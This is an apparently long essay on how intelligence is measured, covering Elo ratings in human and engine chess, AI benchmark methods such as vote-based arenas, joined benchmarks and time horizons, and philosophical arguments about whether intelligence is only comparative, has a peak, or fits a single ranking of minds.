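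Humman's main argument is that no single number in a player's head determines how well he plays. One player is better at forks and another at building pawn positions, and anybody can lose after a bad night's sleep. Tessa accepts this but says that ratings only require results to be mostly transitive, so that knowing who beat whom helps to predict the next game. Someone with more talent and more practice is likely to be better at both forks and pawn positions. The odds already include bad nights, which are part of the reason Humman beats one of his friends 75% of the time rather than always.

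Tessa is right that two players can have different strengths while one of them is better at almost everything that matters in a game. The story also shows why it is hard for players to recognise the limit of chess skill when they are below it. Humman believes he has learned every important idea in chess because he can't think of one he is missing, but a weaker player could say the same.

Humman also claims that no mind can be more intelligent than a human, because language and abstract thought are the last important abilities a mind can gain. Tessa replies that his arguments against ranking minds would also prove that he is no smarter than a squirrel. She adds that human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while a machine could be the size of a building. These are good reasons to doubt that humans are the peak, but they leave open whether there is a peak above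 humans.

Yudkowsky gives Tessa a contest, chess, that has fixed rules, one aim and a result both players accept. Assi tells Humman that Humman surely knows many things Assi doesn't, but that chess is a smaller world, in which "it is possible for one player to be just better than another". To extend the argument to intelligence in general, we would need evidence that comparisons across very different tasks are mostly transitive too. Tessa mentions that people who are good at chess tend to be above average at other mental tasks. That is some evidence about humans, but the pattern needn't hold for machines, which can play superhuman chess and do nothing else.

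Tessa also tries to explain ratings by the quality of moves. She says that in most positions, the stronger player's likely move is better than the weaker player's. The blogger apriiori, in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, objects that a good move against one opponent can be a bad one against another. Elite players study their opponents' habits and sometimes choose an opening that engines rate slightly lower, because the opponent won't be prepared for it. A move that loses against perfect play can also be a wiser choice than one that wins, if the winning line is so long and difficult that the player would probably make a mistake.

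apriiori also imagines a society that has copied our chess tournaments but admires interesting play more than victory. One of its champions picks moves according to the digits of π. Ratings there would still record who wins, but they would reveal little about who could win if they tried. The blogger agrees that Elo works well for human chess. It works partly because the players want the same thing, and that is another assumption Yudkowsky gets for free by writing about chess.

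Readers of the story disagreed about whether style matters in the real top tier. One cited the spinning-top research and argued that Humman had described a real effect but placed it at the wrong skill level, since differences of style matter less as players improve. Another answered that they might matter more among the very best, because those players are so close in strength that a small advantage in style can decide who wins. Both can be true, because cycles can weaken towards the top while the gaps in rating shrink even faster.

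### The best humans, the best engines and the effect of draws

The gaps at the top of human chess are small. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen first in December 2026 with 2,804 points, his lowest rating since 2010, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura both 12 points behind. A 12-point lead predicts a score of 51.7% for the higher-rated player. An opening that gave Carlsen a little trouble could easily make Caruana the favourite in their games.

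Chess programs, or engines, are far stronger than any human, but their ratings don't measure by how much. Stefan Pohl, who runs test matches between engines, set Stockfish 19's rating to 3,905 and measured other engines from there (Pohl, 2026). That rating is 1,101 points above Carlsen's, and by Elo's formula Carlsen would score one point in about 570 games. But Pohl calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks that no realistic human-style ratings exist for superhuman engines. The engines on his list play each other, so he could add or subtract 500 points from every rating without changing any prediction about their games.

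The same engine can have different ratings on different lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4,093 points on a list for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions, and at 3,829 on a list for Chess324, a similar variant. The two ratings come from separate pools with separate zeros, so the 264-point difference does not mean that Stockfish is that much weaker at Chess324. The order at the top also differs. An engine called Reckless leads the Fischer random list by 8 points, which is within the margin of error, and Stockfish leads the Chess324 list by 7.

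Ratings also bunch together when good players draw most of their games. Pohl starts his games from openings chosen to prevent draws, but 63.4% of the 27,000 games still ended in a draw. White won 9,835 games and Black won only 40, which suggests that these openings strongly favor White. Stockfish 19 scored 55.0% against the other engines, most of them older versions of itself, and its rating is 35 points above their average.

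A flawless player with the same score would have the same lead. Suppose that it never loses to the best engine, wins a tenth of their games and draws the rest. Its score is 10% + 45% = 55%, and solving Elo's formula for the difference gives

400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45) ≈ 35 points

On Pohl's list, this player would have a rating of about 3,940, though no opponent could ever beat it.

| Games won by the flawless player (the rest drawn) | Score | Rating lead |
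|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 7 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 95% | 511 |
| 100% | 100% | no finite value |

The flawless player is the same in every row, and only its opponent changes. Its lead is small when the opponent rarely makes a mistake that loses the game. If the best engine improved until it drew every game against the flawless player, the lead would shrink to zero. In a game without draws, a player who always won would have no finite rating, like a person who answers every question correctly in Rasch's model. A peak in playing strength may therefore appear as a rating just above the runner-up's or as an infinite rating.

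A flawless chess player can have a low Elo rating, because Elo rewards beating opponents rather than being impossible to beat. A reader of Yudkowsky's story imagined two bots that never turn a won position into a draw or a drawn position into a loss. One sets as many traps as it can and beats every human. The other offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn and otherwise gives its opponent as few chances as possible to go wrong. If chess is a draw with best play, both are unbeatable. But a player who draws every game gets a rating near the average of its opponents, so the second bot might be rated 3,800 among engines and less than 1,000 among beginners.

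### How AI systems are ranked

People who compare AI systems usually begin with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A benchmark is *saturated* once the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer separate them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Today's scales differ mainly in how they handle saturation.

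On Chatbot Arena, people read two answers to the same question and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into Elo-style ratings. A lead of 70 points means that voters prefer the higher-rated system about 60% of the time. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo ratings carry no information about the task, so a system's lead could come from poetry, programming or both. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) points out that pooled votes from people with different tastes can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

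Voters also tend to reward long and flattering answers. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having language models play games. Its chess ratings set the lowest-rated model at 0. Of the models available in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 1,325 points, followed by o3 with 1,009, GPT-5.2 with 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 236. The rating formula predicts that the model at 0 would score about one point in 2,000 games against Gemini 3 Pro, but each pair played only 40 games. This gap therefore depends on results against models rated in between, and on the assumption that odds multiply along the chain of models.

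The order was different in poker. GPT-5.2 came first and Gemini 3 Pro came eighth out of ten. GPT-5 mini lost by far the most chips overall, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. Like chess ratings, these ratings measure strength at one game.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that contests don't saturate, because the opponents improve along with the players. Engine chess is a partial counterexample, since the best programs draw so often that testers have to start them from lopsided positions to learn which is better. Ratings based on votes could saturate too. If voters could no longer judge the differences between two systems' answers, the systems' ratings would converge even if one system was far more capable.

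**Composite indices.** A composite index averages a system's scores on several benchmarks. Its maker chooses the benchmarks and their weights, and these choices can change the ranking. If one system scores 90% in mathematics and 60% in law, and another scores 70% and 75%, the first leads by 2.5 points with equal weights. Adding a second law test with the same results puts the second system ahead.

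Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a way to choose the weights without human judgement. In an imaginary game, one player picks a system and the other picks a task it does badly on, and the tasks chosen in the game's equilibrium determine the scores. Duplicating a task therefore doesn't change the scores. Under this method, human players tied with the best programs on a collection of Atari video games. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may judge systems on just a few tasks and ignore the rest of the data.

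**Joined benchmarks.** Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a model with capability *C* gets the following score on a benchmark with difficulty *D*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is Rasch's curve with an added number *a*, which describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. No model has to take every test. If some models took an easy and a medium benchmark, and others took the medium and a hard one, the overlaps connect the easy benchmark to the hard one, much as Thurstone connected children of different ages.

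Any such scale can be shifted and stretched without changing its predictions, so the researchers fixed it by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense puzzles, to 0 and its *a* to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. With a harder benchmark as the zero point, GPT-4 could have had a negative capability. This is another interval scale, so the ratio of 2.65 to 1.60 is not meaningful.

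The researchers admit that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Even so, the predictions were fairly accurate for benchmarks with plenty of data.

**Time horizons.** METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures AI ability in human working time. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimate the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to 50%. A model with a *time horizon* of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours.

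The demand scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* and those of Romero and colleagues, both described earlier, assign levels to questions, so a system's score does not change just because a better system appears.

| Method | What fixes the zero | What fixes the unit | When tests saturate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and games | a convention, such as the weakest model at 0 | odds of 10 to 1 for every 400 points | draws or undecided votes compress the ratings |
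| Composite index | no correct answers on any test | one percentage point of the average | scores bunch near 100 and the maker replaces tests |
| Joined benchmarks | the difficulty of WinoGrande | how sharply WinoGrande scores rise | researchers add harder benchmarks that overlap with old ones |
| Time horizon | no working time | a minute or hour of human work | testers need longer tasks and people to time on them |
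| Demand scale | a question that requires none of the ability | one level of the written rubric, or a fixed drop in the share of people who succeed | authors need harder questions and new levels |

Composite indices have a highest possible score, but it is a limit of the tests. If two systems both scored 100, one might still be much better than the other. Joining benchmarks postpones this problem as long as people keep writing harder ones. If a system had a perfect score on every benchmark, no finite capability would fit its results best, as in Rasch's model. Ho and colleagues would still get a finite number, because their method penalises very large values, but that number would depend on the penalty. Their method probably also overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because few models score well on them at first.

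Time horizons have a real zero and a familiar unit, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one, but the model with the longer horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. Ho and colleagues compared their own scale with METR's and found that each extra unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40. Their best-fitting curve explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, which is steady growth on Ho's scale but exponential growth on METR's, where horizons become almost eight times as long every year. The models and their order are nearly the same on both scales, as with Hutter's two ways of scoring chess programs.

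Scales based on human performance also need people who can do the tasks. To give a task a time horizon of ten years, testers would have to find people who had worked on it for ten years, or guess. On Romero and colleagues' scale with base 10, a question that only one of the world's eight billion people could answer would be at level 9.9. If nobody could answer it, the share would be zero and the formula would give it no finite level, so the scale couldn't distinguish two such questions even if one was much harder.

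## Whether comparative measurement shows that intelligence is only comparative

IQs depend on a norming sample, Elo ratings on a pool of rivals, and benchmark scores on questions that somebody chose. It is tempting to conclude that intelligence consists of nothing but such comparisons, and that it therefore has no peak. In steps, the argument is:

1. Every score of intelligence comes from a comparison with a reference group, a rival or a chosen test.
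2. If people can measure something only by comparison, it exists only as comparison.
3. A property that exists only as comparison has no peak.

Therefore intelligence has no peak. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject at least one of the premises.

### Comparison with a unit and comparison with a group

Premise 1 is true if any comparison counts, but then it is also true of mass and length. Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, describes all measurement as estimating the ratio between a magnitude and a unit. A two-kilogram bag of rice has twice the mass of the standard kilogram, which until 2019 was a metal cylinder kept near Paris, but this comparison doesn't imply that the bag has no mass of its own.

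Rank in a group is a different kind of comparison. A two-kilogram bag would still weigh two kilograms if every other bag in the shop became heavier, but a woman's IQ would fall if the people in the norming sample did better. A score on a fixed test is like the weight, because a child who answers 41 of 60 questions correctly would have the same score if no other child had taken the test. The score does depend on which questions the publisher chose, but that is different from depending on how other people perform. When a reader asked whether intelligence is relative to the observer, the philosopher Church (2009) replied that it is relative to the definition, the means of measurement and the type of intelligence at issue.

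So premise 1 is false if it means that every score compares a mind with other minds.

### How temperature went from ranks to amounts

Premise 2 moves from how people measure something to what it is. In the Middle Ages, the same reasoning would have shown that temperature has no amounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle classed hotness, justice and paleness as qualities, which come in degrees but are not quantities. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, describes how Aristotle's medieval followers defended this view. They argued that two rods placed end to end make a longer rod, but two warm bodies in contact do not make a hotter one. The early instruments, called thermoscopes, didn't refute this argument, because they showed only which of two things was hotter.

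*Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, is a history of how that changed. Investigators first needed fixed points, and even the boiling point of water was unreliable. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo retells Chang's story of Jean-André De Luc, who spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the air. The water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled, explosively. Steam at standard pressure turned out to be a steadier reference.

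A scale also needs degrees between its fixed points. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book of the same name, compares mercury, alcohol and water thermometers that give the same readings at 0 and 100. When the mercury thermometer showed 50, the alcohol one showed 44 and the water one 26. Above a few degrees, all three rank objects in the same order, but they give different sizes for the differences in temperature. An experimenter would already have to know the temperature to find out which liquid expands evenly.

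In the nineteenth century, Henri Victor Regnault got round this by asking only whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when their makers varied the details. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled with different densities of air stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other. This ruled out mercury as the standard, because its readings depended on the glass, but it didn't prove that air thermometers were right.

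The theory came from the study of heat engines, which take in heat at a hot place, turn part of it into work and give off the rest at a cold place. Sadi Carnot argued in 1824 that in an ideal engine, the share that becomes work depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine runs on steam, air or anything else. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used this to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. On his scale of 1854, the ratio of the two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given off. If an ideal engine takes in 400 joules and gives off 300, the hot place has 4/3 the temperature of the cold one. For example, the hot place could be at 400 kelvin (127 °C) and the cold one at 300 kelvin (27 °C). Experiments on real gases then showed that the air thermometer had been nearly right. According to the NYU notes, it was off by about 0.4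 degrees at 300 °C.

Even in thermodynamics, there was some choice of scale. In 1848, Thomson had proposed a different scale, on which a unit of heat does the same work whenever it drops by one degree, at any temperature. It puts temperatures in the same order as the later scale, but in modern terms it is the logarithm of that scale, so absolute zero lies infinitely far down. Hutter's two ways of scoring chess programs differ in the same way, since only one of them has an end.

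For intelligence to gain an absolute scale, as temperature did, somebody would have to find a law that connects it to something already measured in amounts, such as computation or time. The law would have to hold for any kind of mind, as Carnot's does for any working substance. The bits of difficulty in *Artificiality's First Exam* are one candidate for such a scale, and Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, a weighted sum of an agent's rewards over all computable environments, is another. But trials with twelve language models fall far short of Regnault's test. That test would require researchers to build several versions of an exam by the same method but from different material, and give them to people, animals and programs of many designs. The versions would have to give the same gaps between minds as well as the same order.

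The search for absolute zero also shows that extrapolation can mislead. Guillaume Amontons extended the line relating the pressure of air to its temperature down to zero pressure, and took that point to be the complete absence of heat. He came fairly close to the true value of −273 °C (−460 °F). Others used a method based on the assumption that melting ice takes in heat only because water has a larger heat capacity than ice. William Irvine got −900 °F this way, and Lavoisier and Laplace got values from −600 to −14,000 °C. Thurstone's zero of intelligence, the point where the spread of scores would vanish, is the same kind of extrapolation. Without a theory, we can't tell whether it is roughly right, like Amontons's, or far off, like Irvine's.

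Some psychologists find this history encouraging, and Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, thinks temperature is a better model for mental attributes than measurement theory provides. Michell replies that one success doesn't show that everything with degrees has amounts. He is right, but premise 2 needs the opposite claim, that a lack of measured amounts shows there are none. Critics often confuse the complaint that a procedure gives only an order with the complaint that the attribute itself has only an order, and Larroulet Philippi separates the two. Someone who worries that happiness surveys might track happiness logarithmically is assuming that happiness comes in amounts.

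The claim that intelligence itself is only comparative needs its own evidence. The nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes von Kries thought that one pain could not be exactly ten times as strong as another, because the steps between weak and strong pains are not all of one kind. Something similar might be true of intelligence. Learning to speak doesn't seem to be just a matter of having more of what makes someone quicker at arithmetic. But von Kries relied on what he could conceive, and Aristotle's followers had found amounts of hotness just as hard to conceive. Larroulet Philippi concludes that neither the pessimists nor the optimists have made their case yet.

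### Whether anything has a mass of its own

Someone could defend premise 2 more boldly by arguing that even mass is only comparative. *Absolutists* think that each object has a mass of its own, and that one object is twice as massive as another because of those masses. *Comparativists* think that the mass relations between objects are at least as basic as the masses themselves. *The Π-Theorem as a Guide to Quantity Symmetries* (Jalloh 2023) begins with a thought experiment by the mathematician Henri Poincaré, in which everything in the universe becomes a thousand times larger overnight and nobody notices, because the rulers have grown too.

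In 2013, the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta made a similar argument about mass. If every mass doubled, he argued, the laws of physics would still hold and nobody could observe any difference, since every balance would tip as before. He reasoned that a property that can change without any observable difference is not a basic part of reality, so the masses of single objects are not basic, and only the mass relations between objects might be.

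The philosopher David Baker found that the doubling would be noticeable. A projectile escapes from an airless planet if its speed is at least √(2*GM*/*r*), where *M* is the planet's mass, *r* its radius and *G* the gravitational constant. For a planet like Earth, that speed is 11.2 kilometres per second, and it would rise to 15.8 if all masses doubled. A projectile launched at 13 would therefore escape before the doubling and fall back after it, even though the mass ratios, distances and speeds at launch are the same in both cases. Baker (2014), in *Some Consequences of Physics for the Comparative Metaphysics of Quantity*, concludes that comparativists have to count some systems as indeterministic even though the physics predicts a single outcome. Martens, in *The (un)detectability of absolute Newtonian masses*, adds that a distant particle detector that registers the projectile only if it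 escapes would in effect detect absolute mass.

A comparativist can answer that if *G* halved when the masses doubled, the projectile would still escape. Jalloh argues that absolutists can resist this reply only by holding that the laws of nature fix the value of *G*.

Even if comparativism were true of intelligence, it would lend little support to the argument about peaks. Comparativists about mass agree that one object can have exactly twice the mass of another. They deny only that this ratio holds because of a mass intrinsic to each object. So intelligence could be comparative in their sense and still have meaningful ratios, which a mere ranking lacks.

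Patterns in the comparisons also give a reason to think that something lies behind them. If A is twice as massive as B, and B is three times as massive as C, then A is always six times as massive as C. Jacobs (2023), in *Comparativist Theories or Conspiracy Theories?*, argues that absolute masses explain such patterns, while comparativists have to accept them as a kind of cosmic conspiracy. If Elo's formula worked perfectly, the odds between players in a contest would follow the same pattern, which would be evidence that each player has an amount of playing strength. But real odds multiply only roughly, and some Go programs beat each other in a circle, so the evidence is weaker for players than for masses.

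Tricard (2025), in *The squared mass-ratios puzzle for Comparativism*, doubts that comparativists can even say that one object has twice the mass of another. The ratios 2, 3 and 6 are consistent because 2 × 3 = 6, but their squares are also consistent because 4 × 9 = 36. The relations and the way they combine do not determine which set is correct. Similarly, a player with 3 to 1 odds of beating another could count as three or nine times as strong, as long as we treated every pair the same way.

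### A mind alone in its universe

In an imagined universe with only one mind, Iris lives on a planet with tides. She has no IQ, because there is no norming sample, and no Elo rating, because there is nobody to play. She might still work out how to predict the tides, or she might fail and drown. If intelligence existed only as a comparison between minds, she could be neither intelligent nor stupid in either case.

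A comparativist could compare Iris with minds that do not exist. The philosopher Schwarz suggests a similar reply for physical quantities, whose relations might hold between merely possible objects. This gives Iris a place in a ranking, but it undermines the claim that intelligence is only comparative. The possible minds are the same whatever Iris is like, so her place among them can depend only on facts about her.

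Hutter says that intelligence would have to be defined quite differently in a world with a single inhabitant. He is mostly interested in societies whose members compete for resources, where the ability to survive and replicate is an important part of intelligence. Iris has no competitors, but she still has goals she can achieve or fail to achieve, which is all that Legg and Hutter's own definition requires.

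Barack and Jaegle would object that Iris's intelligence isn't hers alone. In *Extended Intelligence* (2022), they define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context. A battery, a wire and a socket can together light a bulb, though none can do it alone. In the same way, Iris might predict the tides on her planet and fail in a place without a visible moon. If they are right, her intelligence depends on the moon and the sea, not on other minds. They also set a lower limit that needs no ranking. A rock cannot play tennis at all, so it doesn't count as even an extremely bad player.

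A mind could also be impossible to compare with others even when examiners are present. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026) argues that evaluators become less reliable as a system's senses and mental organisation diverge from their own, until they can no longer judge its general intelligence. If premise 2 were true, such a system would have no intelligence once its examiners could no longer judge it.

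### If everyone improved overnight

Suppose that everyone on Earth wakes up better at every kind of thinking, but each person's rank stays the same. The Flynn effect was a modest version of this. Once publishers update their norms, the average IQ is still 100, and chess ratings can stay as they are. If intelligence were only relative standing, nothing would have changed. But engineers now fix faults that baffled them the day before, and mathematicians find proofs they had given up on. As with Baker's projectile, the world develops differently although the relations between the minds are the same.

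In Poincaré's story, the rulers grow along with everything they measure, but here the minds improve while the problems stay the same. The improvement would be hidden only if the problems became harder at the same rate. In Rasch's model, for example, adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every chance of a right answer unchanged.

Some problems do become harder in this way. A poker player gains nothing if her opponents improve as much as she does, and the same is largely true in litigation and war. Other problems, such as factoring a number, cannot become harder in this way. Any given method of finding the factors of 8,051, which are 83 and 97, takes the same number of steps however clever everyone becomes. Mathematics fixes that number of steps, much as absolutists think the laws of nature fix *G*. A purely comparative view therefore suits abilities that people use only against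 each other, but not the ones they use to cure diseases or prove theorems.

Hutter describes a change that the inhabitants of a simulated world could not notice. Faster hardware would speed up their thoughts, clocks and sunsets by the same factor. If they could see outside, the people there would appear slower to them, but not dumber. If the hardware kept accelerating fast enough, the inhabitants could have an endless future within a finite stretch of outside time.

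If only the inhabitants sped up, they would have more time to think between events and could make better decisions, though they would get less new information for each hour of thought. This benefit depends on their speed relative to their surroundings, but it need not support a comparative view of intelligence because, as Hutter argues, speed and intelligence are different things. When the whole world speeds up, an outsider counts more answers per hour, but the inhabitants still take the same number of steps to find each one and are no better at solving problems.

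### Why a comparative property can have a top

Premise 3 is false even for purely comparative properties. "Farther north than" and "farther east than" both only compare places. The North Pole is farther north than any other place on Earth, but no place is farthest east, because anyone who keeps going east returns to the start. Whether such a relation has a top depends on how the places are arranged.

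A more careful version of premise 3 is that if intelligence is only rank within a group, its peak is a peak only for that group. For example, a chess club's best player may not be the best in the city. This version is true, but it doesn't show that there is no peak, because the group may include every possible agent, leaving none outside it who could be cleverer.

The argument's defender could repair it fully only by adding that for every possible mind, a more intelligent one is possible. This premise is about which minds are possible, and it implies the conclusion without the premises about measurement. A better player is always possible in a contest to recite digits of π, provided every player eventually stops, but not in tic-tac-toe, though both contests produce rankings. Finding out which contest intelligence resembles requires looking at what minds do and what limits them, not at how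 we score them.

### "Tall", "full" and "intelligent"

Part of the argument's appeal may come from grammar. In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005), the linguists Christopher Kennedy and Louise McNally sort adjectives by whether their scales have end points. "Full" has a *closed* scale. A glass can be half full or completely full, at which point it can't get any fuller. "Tall" has an *open* scale, so "half tall" and "completely tall" sound wrong. Some scales are closed at only one end. Gold can be completely pure, but calling it completely impure sounds odd.

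The two kinds of adjective also get their standards in different ways. We can tell whether a glass is full by looking at the glass, but we need a comparison class to judge whether a man is tall, since a man who is tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player.

"Intelligent" is used like "tall". "Half intelligent" and "completely intelligent" sound wrong, while "intelligent for a dog" sounds fine. "A perfectly intelligent woman" also sounds fine, but it normally means that she is intelligent enough, not that nobody could surpass her. The word's need for a comparison class can make the property seem to need one too.

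But the grammar of "intelligent" doesn't settle whether intelligence comes in amounts or has a peak. "Tall" also needs a comparison class, and height is a standard example of an amount. "Fast" has an open scale, since nothing is completely fast, but speed has a physical maximum. Some words close to "intelligent" have closed scales. For example, an agent can be perfectly rational, and a tic-tac-toe strategy can be completely flawless. Intelligence defined in one of these ways has a peak, even though the everyday word has an open scale.

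### Rank and moral standing

Many philosophers base *moral standing*, or how much a being counts morally, on the capacity to feel. If it depends on intelligence instead, it should depend on how much intelligence a being has, not on how it ranks. If full standing belonged to the most intelligent species on Earth, humans would lose it when a more intelligent species arrived and regain it if that species left, although nothing about humans had changed. If both species died out, chimpanzees might gain full standing without becoming any more intelligent.

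A threshold avoids this. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan defends the view that beings who can respond to moral reasons are persons, and that all persons have equal status even if some reason much better than others. Such a threshold requires only a ranking with a fixed mark on it, like "harder than topaz" on the Mohs scale, and not amounts of intelligence. But the mark has to be a capacity, because a percentile would move whenever the population changed.

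Jeff McMahan raises a difficulty for this view in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). If humans have higher status than animals because of their greater mental capacities, then beings with far greater capacities than ours might have higher status than we do. Those who believe in a single threshold have to explain why there isn't another one above us. Nicholas Agar (2013) thinks that such a status is possible and that it would be wrong to create beings who have it, because others might then be justified in sacrificing ordinary humans for their sake. Thomas Douglas replied the same year that ordinary humans might lose some protection from harm, but that the distribution of protection across all beings, including the new ones, need not get worse.

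Standing could also increase with the amount of intelligence, without any threshold. An ordinary person's standing would then stay the same when a more intelligent being arrived, but the newcomer's interests would count for more if the two conflicted. To work out how much more, we would need a scale on which the distance between them is meaningful, and nobody has yet built one that reaches far beyond the human range.

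## Whether all minds fit into one ranking

People who ask whether a machine is smarter than a human usually assume that any two minds can be ranked as equally intelligent or one above the other. If some pairs cannot be ranked, there may be several minds that no other mind surpasses, and no single most intelligent one.

### The ladder and its critics

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls the assumption that all minds fit into one ranking the linear model of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that talk of an "intelligence explosion" depends on this model, because a graph of intelligence growing over time needs a single vertical axis. The common story in which AI rises from narrow skills to human level and then to superintelligence also depends on it.

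In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017), who writes about technology, compares the idea that all minds fit into one ranking to a ladder. He argues that if the idea were right, we should be able to rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses, horses and gorillas by intelligence, and that there is no scientific evidence of such an order. A squirrel, he says, can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but squirrels are bad at many things we find easy. Kelly thinks every mind has a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. He adds that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

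A machine that did better than every human at everything that takes thought would be smarter than humans, however we weighed remembering where acorns are buried against doing algebra. Kelly predicts that no single machine will outperform humans at everything we do. He may be right, but his prediction makes sense only if "better than humans at everything" means something.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case against a single ranking. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and there are very many possible goals and environments. To get a single number, someone would have to sort tasks into types, weight each type, test the mind on all of them and combine the results, perhaps with a penalty for doing very badly at something important. A mind might score 3.56 under one such model, but another model, about as plausible, would always give a very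 different result.

The choice of tasks is as open to dispute as their weights. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that this ability belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. Humans also fail in most of the places where a mind could exist, such as the deep sea or the centre of a star, and are much worse than dolphins at echolocation.

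Barack and Jaegle go further and hold that the intelligences of agents adapted to different niches cannot be measured on a common scale, because they think intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context. But an examiner can often give two agents the same task in the same context and see which does better. The difficulty is combining the results from many tasks and contexts, which again requires choosing how to weight them.

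### Whether humans are general

We might try to avoid weights by ranking minds by how general they are, with humans as the model of a general mind. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, deny that humans are general in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution fitted us to the tasks our ancestors needed for survival, and that we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots. For example, they call Magnus Carlsen good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. But this point is about the word "good" and doesn't change the order of players, in which Carlsen still ranks above other humans and below the engines.

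Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that a human brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two positions are compatible. If Hassabis is right, all minds of this kind could eventually learn the same things, so they could be ranked only by how quickly they learn and how much data they need.

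Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. For example, suppose a program has seen the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to guess the third. If all eight strings are equally common, every method of guessing is right half the time. If all possible problems count equally, no mind is better on average than any other, so ranking minds requires giving some problems more weight than others.

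They also argue that a system that puts all its energy into one task should beat a system that spreads the same energy over many. Suppose that a system's score on a task equals the computation it devotes to that task, and that each system has 10 units to divide between two tasks. A generalist scores 5 and 5, and two specialists score 10 and 0, or 0 and 10. None of the three beats another at both tasks. But a fourth system with 30 units could score 15 and 15 and beat all three at both. The trade-offs that Kelly and Goldfeder's group describe are therefore a reason to expect no single ranking among minds with similar resources, but a weaker reason when one mind has far more resources than the others.

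### Two doors

The fourth system dominates the other three, in the sense used for Ada, Bo and Cy earlier. For agents that act in environments and collect rewards, the definition is that agent *p* dominates agent *q* if

V(*p*, *e*) ≥ V(*q*, *e*) for every environment *e*, with > for at least one

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The resulting order uses no weights, so nobody can call it arbitrary, but it leaves many pairs of minds unordered. If skills at different tasks were unrelated and ties never happened, one mind in a pair would beat the other at all of three tasks in 1 case in 4, and at all of ten tasks in 1 case in 512.

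Sometimes no agent can come first. Imagine two worlds, each with a left door and a right door. In the first world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 and the right door to 0, and in the second the rewards are swapped. The agent chooses once, without knowing which world it is in. If it goes left with probability *p*, its expected reward is *p* in the first world and 1 − *p* in the second. Any change in *p* that raises its expected reward in one world lowers it by the same amount in the other, so no agent dominates another and there is no peak.

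Learning helps if the agent can try again. These are the scores after 100 choices in the same world:

| Agent | Reward if left pays | Reward if right pays |
|---|---|---|
| always goes left | 100 | 0 |
| always goes right | 0 | 100 |
| starts left, switches after a failure | 100 | 99 |
| starts right, switches after a failure | 99 | 100 |

Each learner dominates the stubborn agent that starts with the same door. Neither learner dominates the other, so there is still no peak, but their scores differ by only one point in each world. The lack of a peak matters much more when an agent can't recover from its first mistake.

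If every computable environment counts, dominance can't rank any agent above another, because some environments make a single mistake permanent. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any two agents that behave differently, they construct an environment that leads both to the point where their actions first differ, then gives the full reward forever to the supposedly worse agent and zero forever to the other. Even a brilliant agent therefore doesn't dominate one that does nothing, since the idle agent does better in one of these environments.

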